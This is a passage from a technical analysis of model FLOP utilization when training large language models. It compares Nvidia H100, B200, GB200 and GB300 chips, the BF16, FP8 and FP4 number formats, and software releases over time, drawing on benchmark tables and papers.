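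$$\frac{\text{idle time}}{\text{working time}} \approx \frac{p-1}{v\,m}$$

In the H100 run, *p* is 4, *v* is 5 and *m* is 16, so the idle time is about 4% of the working time. In the GB200 run, *p* is 8, *v* is 10 and *m* is 8, so the idle time is about 9%. Without this idle time, MFU would be about 37% on the H100 and 36% on the GB200, and the gap would shrink from more than two percentage points to less than one.

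For LoRA, MFU is 7% lower on the GB200 in relative terms. Pipelines do not explain this drop, because idle time by this formula is under 1% on both chips. The relative drop is 10% for Nemotron 3 Nano, a small MoE model that combines attention with Mamba layers. It does only about 22 billion operations per token, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. A model this small gives the tensor cores less work between other steps, so the parts of the system that did not speed up 2.5-fold may slow it more.

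For Qwen3-235B, MFU fell from 32% on the H100 to 30% on the GB200. This drop is harder to attribute to the number format, since both runs used BF16. But the GB200 result reflects one stage of software development, and the two runs used different layouts. In release 25.11, Nvidia's GB300 reached 907 TFLOP/s on the same model in BF16, or 36% of peak, so the GB300 has a higher MFU than the H100 on this model too.

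### Why the GB300 does better at the same peak

The GB300 has the same BF16 and FP8 peaks as the GB200, yet it trains Llama 3.1 405B 24% faster. In *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* (2026), Nvidia attributes the GB300's training advantage to its FP4 throughput, larger memory and higher power ceiling. These runs use BF16 and 8-bit formats, not FP4, so only memory and power remain of those three explanations.

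Power probably matters most for the Llama models. Tom's Hardware gives limits of 1,200 watts for Blackwell and 1,400 for Blackwell Ultra, a rise of 17%. A higher limit lets the chip hold a higher clock during large GEMMs. The earlier estimate was that a 1,000-watt B200 could sustain 2,650–2,840 TFLOP/s on large MXFP8 GEMMs alone. A GB300 averages 2,646 TFLOP/s over a complete training step, including time spent on other work, which it could hardly do at the B200's power limit.

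A larger memory can help by letting developers split the model over fewer GPUs or avoid some recomputation. For Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia spreads each copy of the model over 64 GPUs on the GB200 and 32 on the GB300. That halves the pipeline's length, but the idle time was already only about 1%, so the shorter pipeline cannot explain a gain of 24%. For Llama 3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, the GB300 is 27% and 21% faster, respectively, even though the listed layouts and batch sizes are the same on both chips.

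Recomputation matters more for DeepSeek-V3. Yan and colleagues recomputed none of the forward pass on the GB300, one component of it on the GB200 and more on the H100. A chip with enough memory to avoid recomputation gets a higher MFU even if its tensor cores are no busier. The GB300's faster exponential unit should also help, but only a little, because attention is only about 4% of the arithmetic in Llama 3.1 405B at this sequence length.

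The GB300 result is therefore consistent with the argument for falling utilization. If that argument is right, MFU should rise when the resources in short supply grow and the peak does not. Nvidia kept the FP8 peak the same and improved other parts of the system, and MFU rose.

### The NVLink domain

The B200 and GB200 use nearly the same GPU, but the B200's NVLink domain has 8 GPUs and the GB200's has 72. The GB200 also has an 11% higher peak throughput and a higher power limit, so comparing the two gives only a rough measure of what the 72-GPU rack contributes.

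| Model | Format | Release | B200 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | MXFP8 | 26.02.01 | 725 (16%) | 1,046 (21%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | BF16 | 26.02.01 | 373 (17%) | 428 (17%) |
| Qwen3-30B | MXFP8 | 26.02.01 | 614 (14%) | 607 (12%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | FP8 | 25.09 | 1,676 (37%) | 1,840 (37%) |

The rack raises MFU by 30% in relative terms for DeepSeek-V3 and hardly changes it for the others. Qwen3-30B fits on eight GPUs, so it doesn't need the larger domain. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it has no experts to exchange tokens with.

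DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. Each of its MoE layers has 256 experts, and the router sends every token to eight of them. In each of these layers, the GPUs that hold the experts must all exchange tokens at once and then return the results in the same way, an operation called an all-to-all.

On the GB200, Nvidia spreads each layer's experts over 64 GPUs, four experts to a GPU, and all the traffic between them stays on NVLink. On H100s, 64 GPUs fill eight servers, and most of the traffic has to cross the slower network between servers. Yan and colleagues estimate that a standard all-to-all would take nearly half of each training step on the H100s. They reduced that time with a specialized communication library and ran much of the remaining communication at the same time as computation, which uses additional memory when the H100 has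 little to spare.

For the B200, Nvidia instead spreads the experts over only eight GPUs, which keeps the exchange within a server, and divides the layers into 16 pipeline stages, compared with four on the GB200. By the formula above, idle time rises from about 1% of working time to 6%. Each GPU also holds twice as many expert weights, which leaves less room for intermediate results. It splits its multiplications among 32 experts per layer instead of four, so each expert gets 1,024 tokens at a time instead of 8,192. That is still enough to keep memory bandwidth from limiting the multiplications, but each multiplication is smaller.

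The GPT-OSS 120B results isolate the effect of the slow network better. In release 26.02, Nvidia spread the model's experts over 64 B200s and got 219 TFLOP/s. In release 26.02.01, it spread them over eight, changed no other listed setting and got 373. The GB200's throughput was 428 in both releases, so the new software had little effect. Communication between servers had therefore reduced the B200's throughput by about 40%. This model is small enough to use groups of eight without a long pipeline, and with that layout the B200's MFU was almost equal to the GB200's.

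Whether the GPUs sit in a rack-scale system or a single server may matter more as arithmetic gets faster. In release 26.06, Nvidia trained GPT-OSS 120B in MXFP8 on Blackwell Ultra. The GB300 rack delivered 1,081 TFLOP/s per GPU and the eight-GPU B300 server delivered 604, although both use the same generation of chip. But Nvidia may have spent less time tuning the server version.

If rack-scale systems are excluded, DeepSeek-V3 supports the claim that MFU falls from one chip generation to the next. An H100 trains the model at 19% of peak, and a B200 in a server with the same number of linked GPUs trains it at 16%. The B200 is only twice as fast, although its peak is 2.27 times as high. On the rack-scale GB200, MFU rises to 21% because Nvidia made the NVLink domain nine times as large. Forecasters who extrapolate that gain would have to assume that the domain will keep growing, which does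 not follow from faster chips.

Yan and colleagues report that, with the communication bottleneck removed, the GB200's CPU became the main constraint because it could not launch kernels fast enough to keep the GPU busy. They eased this constraint by fusing small kernels into larger ones and by using CUDA Graphs, which records a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can launch them together. The ridge points calculated from GPU specifications would not have predicted this problem.

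### A check against MLPerf

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Its results are reviewed, and companies other than Nvidia also submit them. For round 5.0, in June 2025, Nvidia compared two entries that trained Llama 3.1 405B on 512 GPUs each. The Hopper system took 269 minutes and the GB200 system took 121, making the GB200 system 2.2 times as fast.

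That is less than the 2.53-fold rise in peak. If both runs processed the same number of tokens in FP8, MFU was about 12% lower on the GB200. This comparison is better controlled than the Megatron Bridge rows because both runs used the same number of GPUs, but the GB200 result is an early one, from the first MLPerf round to include the system. Nvidia reported its best throughput on this benchmark as 1,960 TFLOP/s, or 39% of peak, compared with 2,129 TFLOP/s in release 26.06.

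The H100 may also do slightly better than the Megatron Bridge tables show. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) report an FP8 MFU of about 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, or roughly 850 TFLOP/s. The GB200's 2,129 TFLOP/s is 2.5 times that, which leaves MFU unchanged. Their figures come from running Nvidia's scripts on an Nvidia cluster, so this second measurement is not independent.

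In MLPerf's test of LoRA fine-tuning on Llama 2 70B, Blackwell's speedup depends on which Hopper chip it is compared with. Eight GB200s finished in 11.1 minutes and eight H100s, in an earlier round, in 27.9, a speedup of 2.5 that is in line with the chips' peak throughputs. After the GB200's round, Nvidia tuned its software further and reported unreviewed times of 10.3 minutes for the GB200 and 21.8 for the H200, a speedup of only 2.1. The GB200's MFU was about 16% lower than that of the H200, which has larger and faster memory than the H100, assuming that both runs did the same amount of work.

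### Differences other than the chip

Nvidia sells all of these chips and tuned all of the Megatron Bridge runs. It has a commercial reason to spend more effort on the newer chips, and the poor H100 results for Qwen3 suggest that it sometimes does. But the H100's kernels had years longer to mature. These biases work in opposite directions, and it is impossible to tell from the tables which is larger.

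The number of GPUs also differs. Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B on 1,024 H100s but only 256 GB200s, and larger clusters usually lose some efficiency to communication. The effect seems small for this model, since Patel and Nishball found nearly the same MFU on 576 H100s as on 2,304. For Llama 3 70B in FP8, MFU fell from 38.1% on 64 H100s to 35.5% on 2,048. The H100 run for DeepSeek-V3 was also four times as large. Nvidia reports that GB300s kept 98.5% of their throughput per GPU when a DeepSeek-V3 run grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, but H100s could lose more because more of their traffic leaves the server.

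For the MoE models, Nvidia forces the router to send the same number of tokens to every expert. In actual training, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the other GPUs have to wait for those with the most popular experts. MFU should therefore be lower in actual training than in these tables on every chip. The loss may be greater when each GPU holds only a few experts, because their loads are less likely to average out. For DeepSeek-V3, each GPU holds four experts per layer in the GB200's layout and 32 in the B200's, so uneven routing could reduce the advantage of the GB200's layout.

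Comparisons between chips can mislead when the software versions differ in age. Nvidia advertises a roughly threefold gain "in a single generation" for DeepSeek-V3, from 606 TFLOP/s on the GB200 to 1,648 on the GB300. The 606 is an early GB200 result. In release 26.06, the GB200 reaches 1,292 and the GB300 the same 1,648, so the GB300 is only 28% faster when both run current software.

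## The same chip in BF16, FP8 and FP4

Comparing number formats on the same chip gives a more consistent result than the earlier comparisons between chips. In each pair of Nvidia results below, the smaller format trains the model faster, but by far less than the rise in peak throughput. MFU, measured against each format's own peak, therefore falls by about a third to two thirds. Some of the potential gain is lost because part of the model stays in BF16, and some because computing scale factors and converting numbers takes time.

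### Nvidia's paired results

Nvidia's Megatron Bridge tables cover several models in two formats on the same chip.

| Model (release) | GPU | Formats | Throughput (TFLOP/s) | Gain in throughput | Gain in peak | MFU at own peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (25.11) | GB300 | BF16 to MXFP8 | 961 to 1,088 | 13% | 100% | 38% to 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (25.11) | GB200 | BF16 to MXFP8 | 782 to 1,003 | 28% | 100% | 31% to 20% |
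| Llama 3 70B (26.02.01) | GB300 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 2,353 to 3,147 | 34% | 200% | 47% to 21% |
| Llama 3 70B (26.02.01) | GB200 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 1,956 to 2,047 | 5% | 100% | 39% to 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (26.06) | GB300 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 2,646 to 3,575 | 35% | 200% | 53% to 24% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (26.06) | GB200 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 2,129 to 2,944 | 38% | 100% | 43% to 29% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (26.06) | GB300 | MXFP8 to NVFP4 | 817 to 839 | 3% | 200% | 16% to 6% |
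| Nemotron 3 Super (26.06) | GB200 | MXFP8 to NVFP4 | 571 to 587 | 3% | 100% | 11% to 6% |

Nvidia chooses a layout for each run, meaning how the model and its training are divided among the GPUs, so some rows reflect more than the change of format. The listed settings match in four rows: DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300, Llama 3.1 405B on the GB300, and both Nemotron rows. The 5% gain for Llama 3 70B on the GB200 is the most misleading. The FP8 run spread the weights over all 64 GPUs and gathered them as needed, while the NVFP4 run split each multiplication between two GPUs and the layers among four. An MXFP8 run with the same layout as the NVFP4 run reached 1,724 TFLOP/s, and NVFP4 was 19% faster than that. On the GB300, which has more memory, the NVFP4 run did not have to split the model at all.

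Switching Llama 3.1 405B from MXFP8 to NVFP4 gives about the expected speedup on the GB200 but not on the GB300. Yan and colleagues found that GEMMs take about 70% of the time for this model. If that holds in MXFP8 and FP4 doubles GEMM speed, the whole step should run 1.54 times as fast. Nvidia measured 1.49 on the GB200 (1,976 TFLOP/s in MXFP8 and 2,944 in NVFP4). On the GB300, a threefold GEMM speedup would make the step 1.88 times as fast, but the measured ratio is again 1.49, so the GB300's additional FP4 throughput seems to have added nothing to the relative gain. Power is one likely reason, since FP4 GEMMs on the similar B300 reached only about half of their peak even when run alone.

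DeepSeek-V3 has less to gain because GEMMs take under half of each training step. Doubling the speed of half the step would make training at most 33% faster. The GB200's 28% gain is close to that limit, though its two runs used different layouts. The GB300 gained only 13%.

Nemotron 3 Super, one of Nvidia's MoE models, gained almost nothing from FP4. Its MFU was already low in MXFP8, so GEMMs can't have taken much of the step. If they ran at 60% of peak, they took about 27% of it on the GB300, and tripling their speed would have raised throughput by 22%. Either Nvidia left many of the model's layers in wider formats, or converting values to FP4 took up most of the time saved.

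### Arithmetic that stays in BF16

An "FP8 run" does only part of its arithmetic in FP8. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, give an unusually clear breakdown. LLMQ is their training program for consumer GPUs and workstations. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it does the following work per token:

| Part of the model | Format | Operations per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers in the transformer blocks | FP8 | 39.2 |
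| Output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary | BF16 | 3.3 |
| Attention | BF16 | 0.6 |

If an FP8 operation takes half as long as a BF16 one, the 43.1 billion operations take as long as 39.2/2 + 3.9 = 23.5 billion BF16 operations. Training can therefore speed up by at most 83%, even if conversions take no time. Schultheis and Alistarh put this limit at 90%, which is higher than the limit calculated from their own operation counts.

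The small BF16 remainder matters more as the peak rises. If a fraction *r* of the operations stays in BF16 and the smaller format's peak is *g* times as high, then

$$\text{speedup} \le \frac{g}{1 + r(g-1)}, \qquad \text{MFU at the format's own peak} \le \frac{1}{1 + r(g-1)}$$

In the 7-billion-parameter model, *r* is 9%, but FP4 recipes usually leave more in BF16. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) recommends keeping about 15% of the linear layers in higher precision, most of them near the end of the network, because training diverged when every linear layer used FP4. Applying that rule to the same model raises *r* to 23%.

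| Format and chip | Peak relative to BF16 | Highest speedup, *r* = 9% | Highest MFU, *r* = 9% | Highest speedup, *r* = 23% | Highest MFU, *r* = 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, GB200 or GB300 | 2 | 1.8 | 92% | – | – |
| FP4, GB200 | 4 | 3.1 | 79% | 2.4 | 60% |
| FP4, GB300 | 6 | 4.1 | 69% | 2.8 | 47% |

These limits assume that the tensor cores always run at full speed. Even then, a run with Nvidia's recipe could use at most 47% of a GB300's FP4 peak. That peak is 50% higher than the GB200's, but the highest possible speedup rises only from 2.4 to 2.8. Faster kernels cannot remove this limit, so developers would have to find a way to train the remaining layers in a smaller format.

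Training runs have started to use lower precision, mostly FP8, for attention and the output layer. In round 5.1 of MLPerf Training, Nvidia moved the inputs of attention's matrix multiplications from BF16 to FP8 for Llama 3.1 8B, which sped up the whole run by 5%. In round 6.0, Nvidia used MXFP8 for both attention and the output layer of DeepSeek-V3. FP4 attention is harder. In *FLAMIA* (2026), an all-4-bit backward pass ran at 571 TFLOP/s, compared with 1,015 in BF16.

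Schultheis and Alistarh also measured how close real runs come to the 83% limit. The table shows how much faster training ran in FP8 than in BF16 on single consumer GPUs and on the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine.

| Parameters | RTX 4090 | RTX 5060 Ti | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20% | 27% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 42% | 46% | 8% |
| 3 billion | 51% | 55% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 59% | 55% | 41% |

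Small models gain little because they spend more of their time outside GEMMs. The Spark gains least because its memory is slow, at about 300 gigabytes per second compared with 448 on the RTX 5060 Ti. Operations limited by memory bandwidth run no faster in FP8, and the conversions add more memory traffic. The gain on the RTX 4090 also slips, to 54%, for a model with 14 billion parameters. The number of tokens per step was the same for every model, so the optimizer, which updates every parameter once per step, took a larger share of the time in this larger model.

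For the 7-billion-parameter model on the RTX 4090, the BF16 run reached an MFU of 71%. The FP8 run was 59% faster, which works out to an MFU of 56% against the FP8 peak. Schultheis and Alistarh instead measure each operation against the peak of the format it used, which gives 61%. So utilization fell by ten percentage points even after allowing for the operations that stayed in BF16. Conversions and other work that did not speed up account for those ten points.

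### Scale factors, conversions and transposes

A linear layer performs three matrix multiplications per training step. Its inputs, weights and output gradients are each used in two of them, and those two sum over different dimensions of the matrix. In MXFP8 and NVFP4, the numbers that share a scale usually lie along the dimension being summed, so the software needs two packed copies of each matrix.

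*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* expresses the trade-off as a condition. MXFP8 makes a multiplication faster only if

$$T_{\text{quantize}} + T_{\text{layout}} + T_{\text{MXFP8 GEMM}} + T_{\text{convert back}} < T_{\text{BF16 GEMM}}$$

For small matrices, the conversions can make MXFP8 slower than BF16. Benchmarks that start the clock after quantization hide this cost.

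A rough calculation shows why the problem gets worse in FP4. Suppose a GB200 processes 16,384 tokens in a layer with an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, and GEMMs reach 60% of peak. The layer's three matrix multiplications take 2.2 milliseconds in FP8. A separate kernel for each matrix reads its BF16 values and writes two FP8 copies. At the full memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s, these kernels take a total of 0.17 milliseconds, or 8% of the GEMM time.

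In NVFP4, the multiplications take only 1.1 milliseconds. Quantization now takes 0.21 milliseconds, or 19% of the GEMM time, because the kernel has to read each matrix once to find its largest value and again to convert it. The operands of a GEMM shrink with the format, which keeps the balance between its arithmetic and memory traffic roughly constant, but the conversion still has to read the BF16 originals.

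Quantization takes relatively more time in narrow layers because its memory traffic grows with the size of the three matrices, while the arithmetic grows with the product of their dimensions. If the weight matrix is only 2,048 wide on one side, as in many MoE experts, quantization takes 17% of the GEMM time in FP8 and 42% in NVFP4. Real kernels do not reach full memory bandwidth, so the actual shares would be higher without fusion.

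Measurements are in the same range. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that quantization can take nearly 20% of the GEMM time in FP8 on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The remedy was to have the activation function's kernel write its output directly in FP8, which halved that kernel's memory traffic.

Nvidia's tables also give some idea of how much MXFP8's finer scales slow training. When Nvidia fine-tuned all of Llama 3 70B on the GB300, MXFP8 was 10% slower than plain FP8 with the same layout (1,877 TFLOP/s compared with 2,083). With LoRA, the difference was less than 1%. LoRA freezes the original weights, so the software can reuse their packed copies and skip computing their gradients, which probably explains most of why the gap was smaller.

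Blackwell's tensor cores do some of this work in hardware. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains that they accept the block scales together with the numbers and apply them during the multiplication. Hopper's tensor cores cannot, so library kernels have to apply the block scales separately. Both generations still need extra work to find the scales and pack the numbers.

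Communication time also shrinks less than the numbers being sent. Sending FP8 numbers between GPUs should take half as long as sending BF16, but *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) reports a speedup of only about 1.6-fold, because the scale factors need their own buffers and synchronization. Including the conversions before and after, the speedup fell to 1.4-fold, and for small transfers it nearly vanished. Some traffic stays in wider formats. LLMQ gathers weights in FP8 but sends gradients in BF16, and Nvidia's NVFP4 recipe uses BF16 to combine results when several GPUs share one multiplication. That recipe also keeps the optimizer's state, including its copy of the weights, and the accumulated weight gradients in 32 bits, so updating the weights takes as long as before.

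### Fused kernels for FP4 training

Hu's work on format-aware fusion shows how much of the overhead better kernels can remove. Hu trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-type model on GB200s with 8,192-token sequences. The BF16 baseline processed 18,812 tokens per second per GPU, a BF16 MFU of 43.6%. Transformer Engine, Nvidia's library for low-precision training, reached a BF16 MFU of 64.0% with NVFP4 in all 32 blocks.

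Hu's kernels avoid the extra HBM reads and writes by producing the packed FP4 operands as soon as the values are computed. In the feed-forward part of a block, for example, one fused stage applies the activation function and outputs the FP4 input for the next multiplication. Another fused stage applies normalization and prepares the inputs for the query, key and value layers. The backward pass has matching fusions, which read each BF16 gradient tile once to produce both packed copies.

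The format determines how much the kernels can fuse. In MXFP4, each tile can finish its own scales immediately, while in NVFP4 all tiles have to wait for the matrix-wide scale. Hu also tried a variant of NVFP4 that replaces this scale with one factor for each tile of rows and one for each tile of columns. These factors stay constant during the summation, so the kernel can multiply the finished result by both, and no tile has to wait.

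In the table, FP4 MFU is a quarter of BF16 MFU because the GB200's FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak. The last column compares each run's training loss with that of the BF16 run after 160 billion tokens.

| Recipe | Speed relative to BF16 | BF16 MFU | FP4 MFU | Loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.00 | 43.6% | – | – |
| Transformer Engine NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 62.7% | 15.7% | 0.9% |
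| Transformer Engine NVFP4 | 1.47 | 64.0% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| Fused NVFP4 | 1.73 | 75.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| Fused NVFP4 with tile scales | 1.77 | 77.0% | 19.3% | 2.2% |
| Fused MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 1.98 | 86.3% | 21.6% | 2.1% |
| Fused MXFP4 | 2.01 | 87.7% | 21.9% | 6.5% |

The Hadamard transform mixes each group of 32 numbers by adding and subtracting them before rounding, so that one unusually large number does not set the scale for the others. It reduced speed by less than 2% and removed most of the excess loss.

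The fastest recipe doubled training speed, but the chip's peak is four times as high in FP4 as in BF16, so MFU measured against each format's own peak fell from 44% to 22%. Much of that shortfall comes from arithmetic that wasn't done in FP4. Attention and the output layer stayed in BF16, and they make up about 19% of the operations, counting only unmasked attention scores. By the formula above, the speedup could be at most about 2.6 times. Hu also tried a low-precision output layer, but it made training slightly slower.

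Some of the measured gain did not come from the number format. The fused runs processed four sequences at a time on each GPU, while the BF16 run processed two. The BF16 run also recomputed slightly more of the forward pass, although it used about 101 gibibytes of memory and the fused MXFP4 runs used about 154. A better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap. Hu's operation count includes the masked half of the attention scores, which Nvidia's count for the Llama models excludes. Excluding it here would lower every MFU in the table by about a ninth without changing the speedups.

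On a B300, the fastest recipe processed 39,307 tokens per second, and Hu reports a BF16 MFU of 101%. The chip was only 4% faster than the GB200, but its MFU exceeds 100% because Hu divides by a lower BF16 peak for the B300 (2,250 TFLOP/s) than for the GB200 (2,500). Against the B300's FP4 peak, which is six times its BF16 peak, utilization was about 17%, lower than the GB200's 22%.

### FP4 in MLPerf

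Throughput tables don't show whether a model learns as much from each token at lower precision. MLPerf times training to a set quality, so its results include the time an FP4 run spends on any extra tokens it needs. Nvidia made the benchmark's first FP4 submissions in round 5.1, in November 2025. It compares its results for Llama 3.1 405B on 512 GPUs with an earlier Hopper run in FP8.

| System and round | Format | Speed relative to Hopper | Peak relative to Hopper | MFU relative to Hopper |
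|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, round 5.0 | FP8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| GB200, round 5.1 | FP4 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 0.63 |
| GB300, round 5.1 | FP4 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 0.55 |

If the Hopper run had an MFU of about 42%, as in Nvidia's tables for this model, FP4 MFU was roughly 27% on the GB200 and 23% on the GB300. Those figures are close to the 29% and 24% in the newer Megatron Bridge results.

The two GB200 rows also give a same-chip comparison, though an imperfect one. Training became about 1.4 times as fast between rounds while peak throughput doubled. That speedup includes general software improvements as well as the change to FP4, so the gain from FP4 alone was probably smaller. Nvidia also ran the last few iterations in FP8 to recover accuracy.

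### Lower utilization and faster training

These results support the format claim. MFU measured against each format's own peak fell in every pair, and on the GB300 it fell by more than half from FP8 to FP4. But on the GB300, NVFP4 also raised delivered throughput for Llama 3.1 405B from 2,646 to 3,575 TFLOP/s, so training on a given number of tokens takes 26% less time on the same chips. MFU for the same runs rose from 106% to 143% when measured against the BF16 peak.

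A developer who pays by the GPU-hour should choose the format with the higher delivered throughput, whatever its MFU. But someone estimating how much training a cluster can do from its FP4 peak needs to use the lower FP4 MFU, because a 40% MFU carried over from BF16 runs would make the estimate about twice as high as it should be.

Training can also be slower in a smaller format. On H100s, for example, Qwen3-235B trained faster in BF16 than in FP8. Different groups at Nvidia tuned the two runs, so the format may not fully explain the difference, but hardware support for FP8 did not guarantee a speedup.

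### Model quality in FP4

FP4 training now comes close to the quality of wider formats if some layers stay in higher precision. In the longest test in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model in FP4 on 10 trillion tokens. Its validation loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training and ended just over 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%, though the FP4 model's average on coding tasks was about three points lower.

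In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) used better rounding and scaling to reduce the gap. After 1 trillion tokens, training loss was less than 1.2% above the BF16 loss for a dense 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-parameter MoE model. Both runs kept the last 15% of layers in BF16. With every layer in NVFP4, the dense model's training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes in their tests did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests of faster FP4 recipes, including Hu's at 160 billion, may miss later problems.

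A developer can recover some of the lost quality by accepting slower training. Nvidia found that switching from NVFP4 to BF16 while the learning rate decays narrows the gap in loss. In its 12-billion-parameter run, the learning rate decayed over the last 20% of the tokens. At the speeds Hu measured with Transformer Engine, using BF16 for those tokens would reduce the overall speedup from 1.47× to about 1.34×.

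## The same chip as its software matures

After a chip ships, better software can raise its MFU by half or more with no change to the hardware, the model or the number format. On the H100, this took most of 2024 for one large dense model. On the GB300, it took about seven months for an MoE model, while a dense model gained only about 5% in that time. The claim that better software does not recover lost utilization is therefore wrong about losses from immature kernels. It is better supported for the loss that comes with FP8, which remained after the H100's software matured.

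### The H100 during 2024

Patel and Nishball followed one benchmark, training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 128 H100s, through a year of releases of Nvidia's NeMo Megatron-LM software. The cluster held four copies of the model, each spread over 32 GPUs, and every training step processed 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Format | MFU, January 2024 | MFU, December 2024 | Delivered throughput (TFLOP/s) |
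|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 34% | 54% | about 340 to 530 |
| FP8 | 29.5% | 39.5% | about 580 to 780 |

The reported gain in throughput was 57% in BF16 and 34% in FP8. Nvidia engineers had written better fused kernels for Hopper's matrix instructions, along with communication routines that occupy fewer SMs. At an assumed $1.42 per GPU-hour, the cost of FP8 training fell from 72 to 54 cents per million tokens.

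FP8 gained less than BF16, so its speed advantage shrank from about 1.7-fold to 1.5-fold. The gap in MFU between the formats widened from 4.5 percentage points to 14.5. Probably the BF16 multiplications themselves improved the most, or some of the overhead specific to FP8 remained. If the new software had mainly cut the time spent outside GEMMs, FP8 would probably have gained more than BF16, because such work takes up a larger share of an FP8 step.

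Utilization for dense models on the H100 then seems to have leveled off. In the same tests, Llama 3.1 405B also ran at about 54% in BF16, and Llama 3 70B ran at 54.5% on 64 GPUs. Llama 3 8B improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025. In Nvidia's own tables, Llama 3 70B in FP8 rose from 727 TFLOP/s in September 2025 to 734 in April 2026.

How long the H100 took to mature is less certain. Patel and Nishball describe January and December 2024, the two ends of the series, as one and two years after mass deployment began. But they also count April 2025 as 23 months after it began, which would make those intervals about 8 and 19 months.

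### Blackwell from November 2025 to June 2026

Nvidia's archived Megatron Bridge tables, combined with the June results, show how the same models fared on Blackwell. Throughput is in TFLOP/s per GPU.

| Model and format | Chip | Release 25.11 | Release 26.06 | Gain | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 | H100 | 737 | 822 | 12% | 37% to 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 | GB200 | 2,053 | 2,129 | 4% | 41% to 43% |
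| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 | GB300 | 2,522 | 2,646 | 5% | 50% to 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3, MXFP8 | GB200 | 1,003 | 1,292 | 29% | 20% to 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3, MXFP8 | GB300 | 1,088 | 1,648 | 51% | 22% to 33% |
| Qwen3-30B, MXFP8 | GB200 | 547 | 936 | 71% | 11% to 19% |
| Qwen3-30B, MXFP8 | GB300 | 666 | 1,041 | 56% | 13% to 21% |

The dense model had little left to gain on Blackwell, since Nvidia's best GB200 result from June 2025 was already 92% of the current figure. Gains of 4–5% are also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases, which reached 8% for Llama 3 70B on the GB200. The H100's 12% gain is also partly a rebound, since that chip had already reached 763 in September 2025.

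The MoE models improved much more, and DeepSeek-V3's rise to a record 1,648 TFLOP/s is the largest absolute gain in the table. The November run of DeepSeek-V3 left out multi-token prediction, an extra module that trains the model to predict more than one token ahead. Later runs include it, which adds about 4% to the operations per token, so the 51% gain in TFLOP/s is a 45% gain in tokens per second. Nvidia also changed how it divided the work, as it normally does between releases. By August the gains had paused, and Nvidia listed 1,635 TFLOP/s on the GB300 and 1,276 on the GB200.

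These results come from Megatron Core, Nvidia's own training software. Developers who use other frameworks started from much further back. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* gives the start and end of each series for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300:

| Framework | Earlier result | Mid-2026 result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | 1,088 TFLOP/s | 1,648 TFLOP/s | 1.5-fold |
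| TorchTitan (PyTorch) | 199 TFLOP/s | 1,197 TFLOP/s | 6-fold |
| JAX | 418 tokens per second | 4,082 tokens per second | nearly 10-fold |

The large multiples mostly reflect poor starting points. The TorchTitan baseline was unoptimized, and JAX's initial 418 tokens per second was only about 105 TFLOP/s, or 2% of the FP8 peak. Even after the improvements, TorchTitan delivered 73% of Megatron Core's throughput and JAX, at 1,025 TFLOP/s, delivered 62%. TorchTitan had roughly reached Megatron Core's level of four months earlier, and JAX was still below Megatron Core's level of the previous November. The choice of framework can therefore affect throughput more than the choice between a GB200 and a GB300.

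Some gains that developers attribute to software come partly from a change of number format. On the B200, PyTorch made DeepSeek-V3 train up to 41% faster in TorchTitan by adding both the MXFP8 format and a faster library for exchanging tokens.

### The threefold gain "in a single generation"

Nvidia's claim of a roughly threefold gain from the GB200 to the GB300 compares software of different ages. Inserting the GB200's result from the June release splits the actual ratio, 2.7, into two factors:

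$$\frac{1{,}648}{606} = \frac{1{,}292}{606} \times \frac{1{,}648}{1{,}292} \approx 2.13 \times 1.28$$

The first factor is the GB200's own improvement, which may not come entirely from software. Nvidia does not give the date or number format of the 606 result. If that run used BF16, part of the gain comes from the switch to MXFP8.

The GB300's 28% lead also depends on software. In the November release, the GB300 was 8% faster than the GB200 on DeepSeek-V3. Its lead grew to 17% in release 26.02.01 and to 28% in June. A possible reason, based on Nvidia's notes on MLPerf Training 6.0, is that some of the newer optimizations use additional memory, which the GB300 has and the GB200 can free only by recomputing more or splitting the model further. A comparison made soon after a chip's launch can therefore understate the hardware's contribution, even when both chips run the same release.

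Nvidia also reports that the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at equal scale in MLPerf 6.0. The supporting chart includes entries from the previous round as well, so some comparisons may again be between newer and older software. The speedup may also reflect the GB300's higher FP4 peak, which does not help a run in MXFP8.

### What the programmers changed

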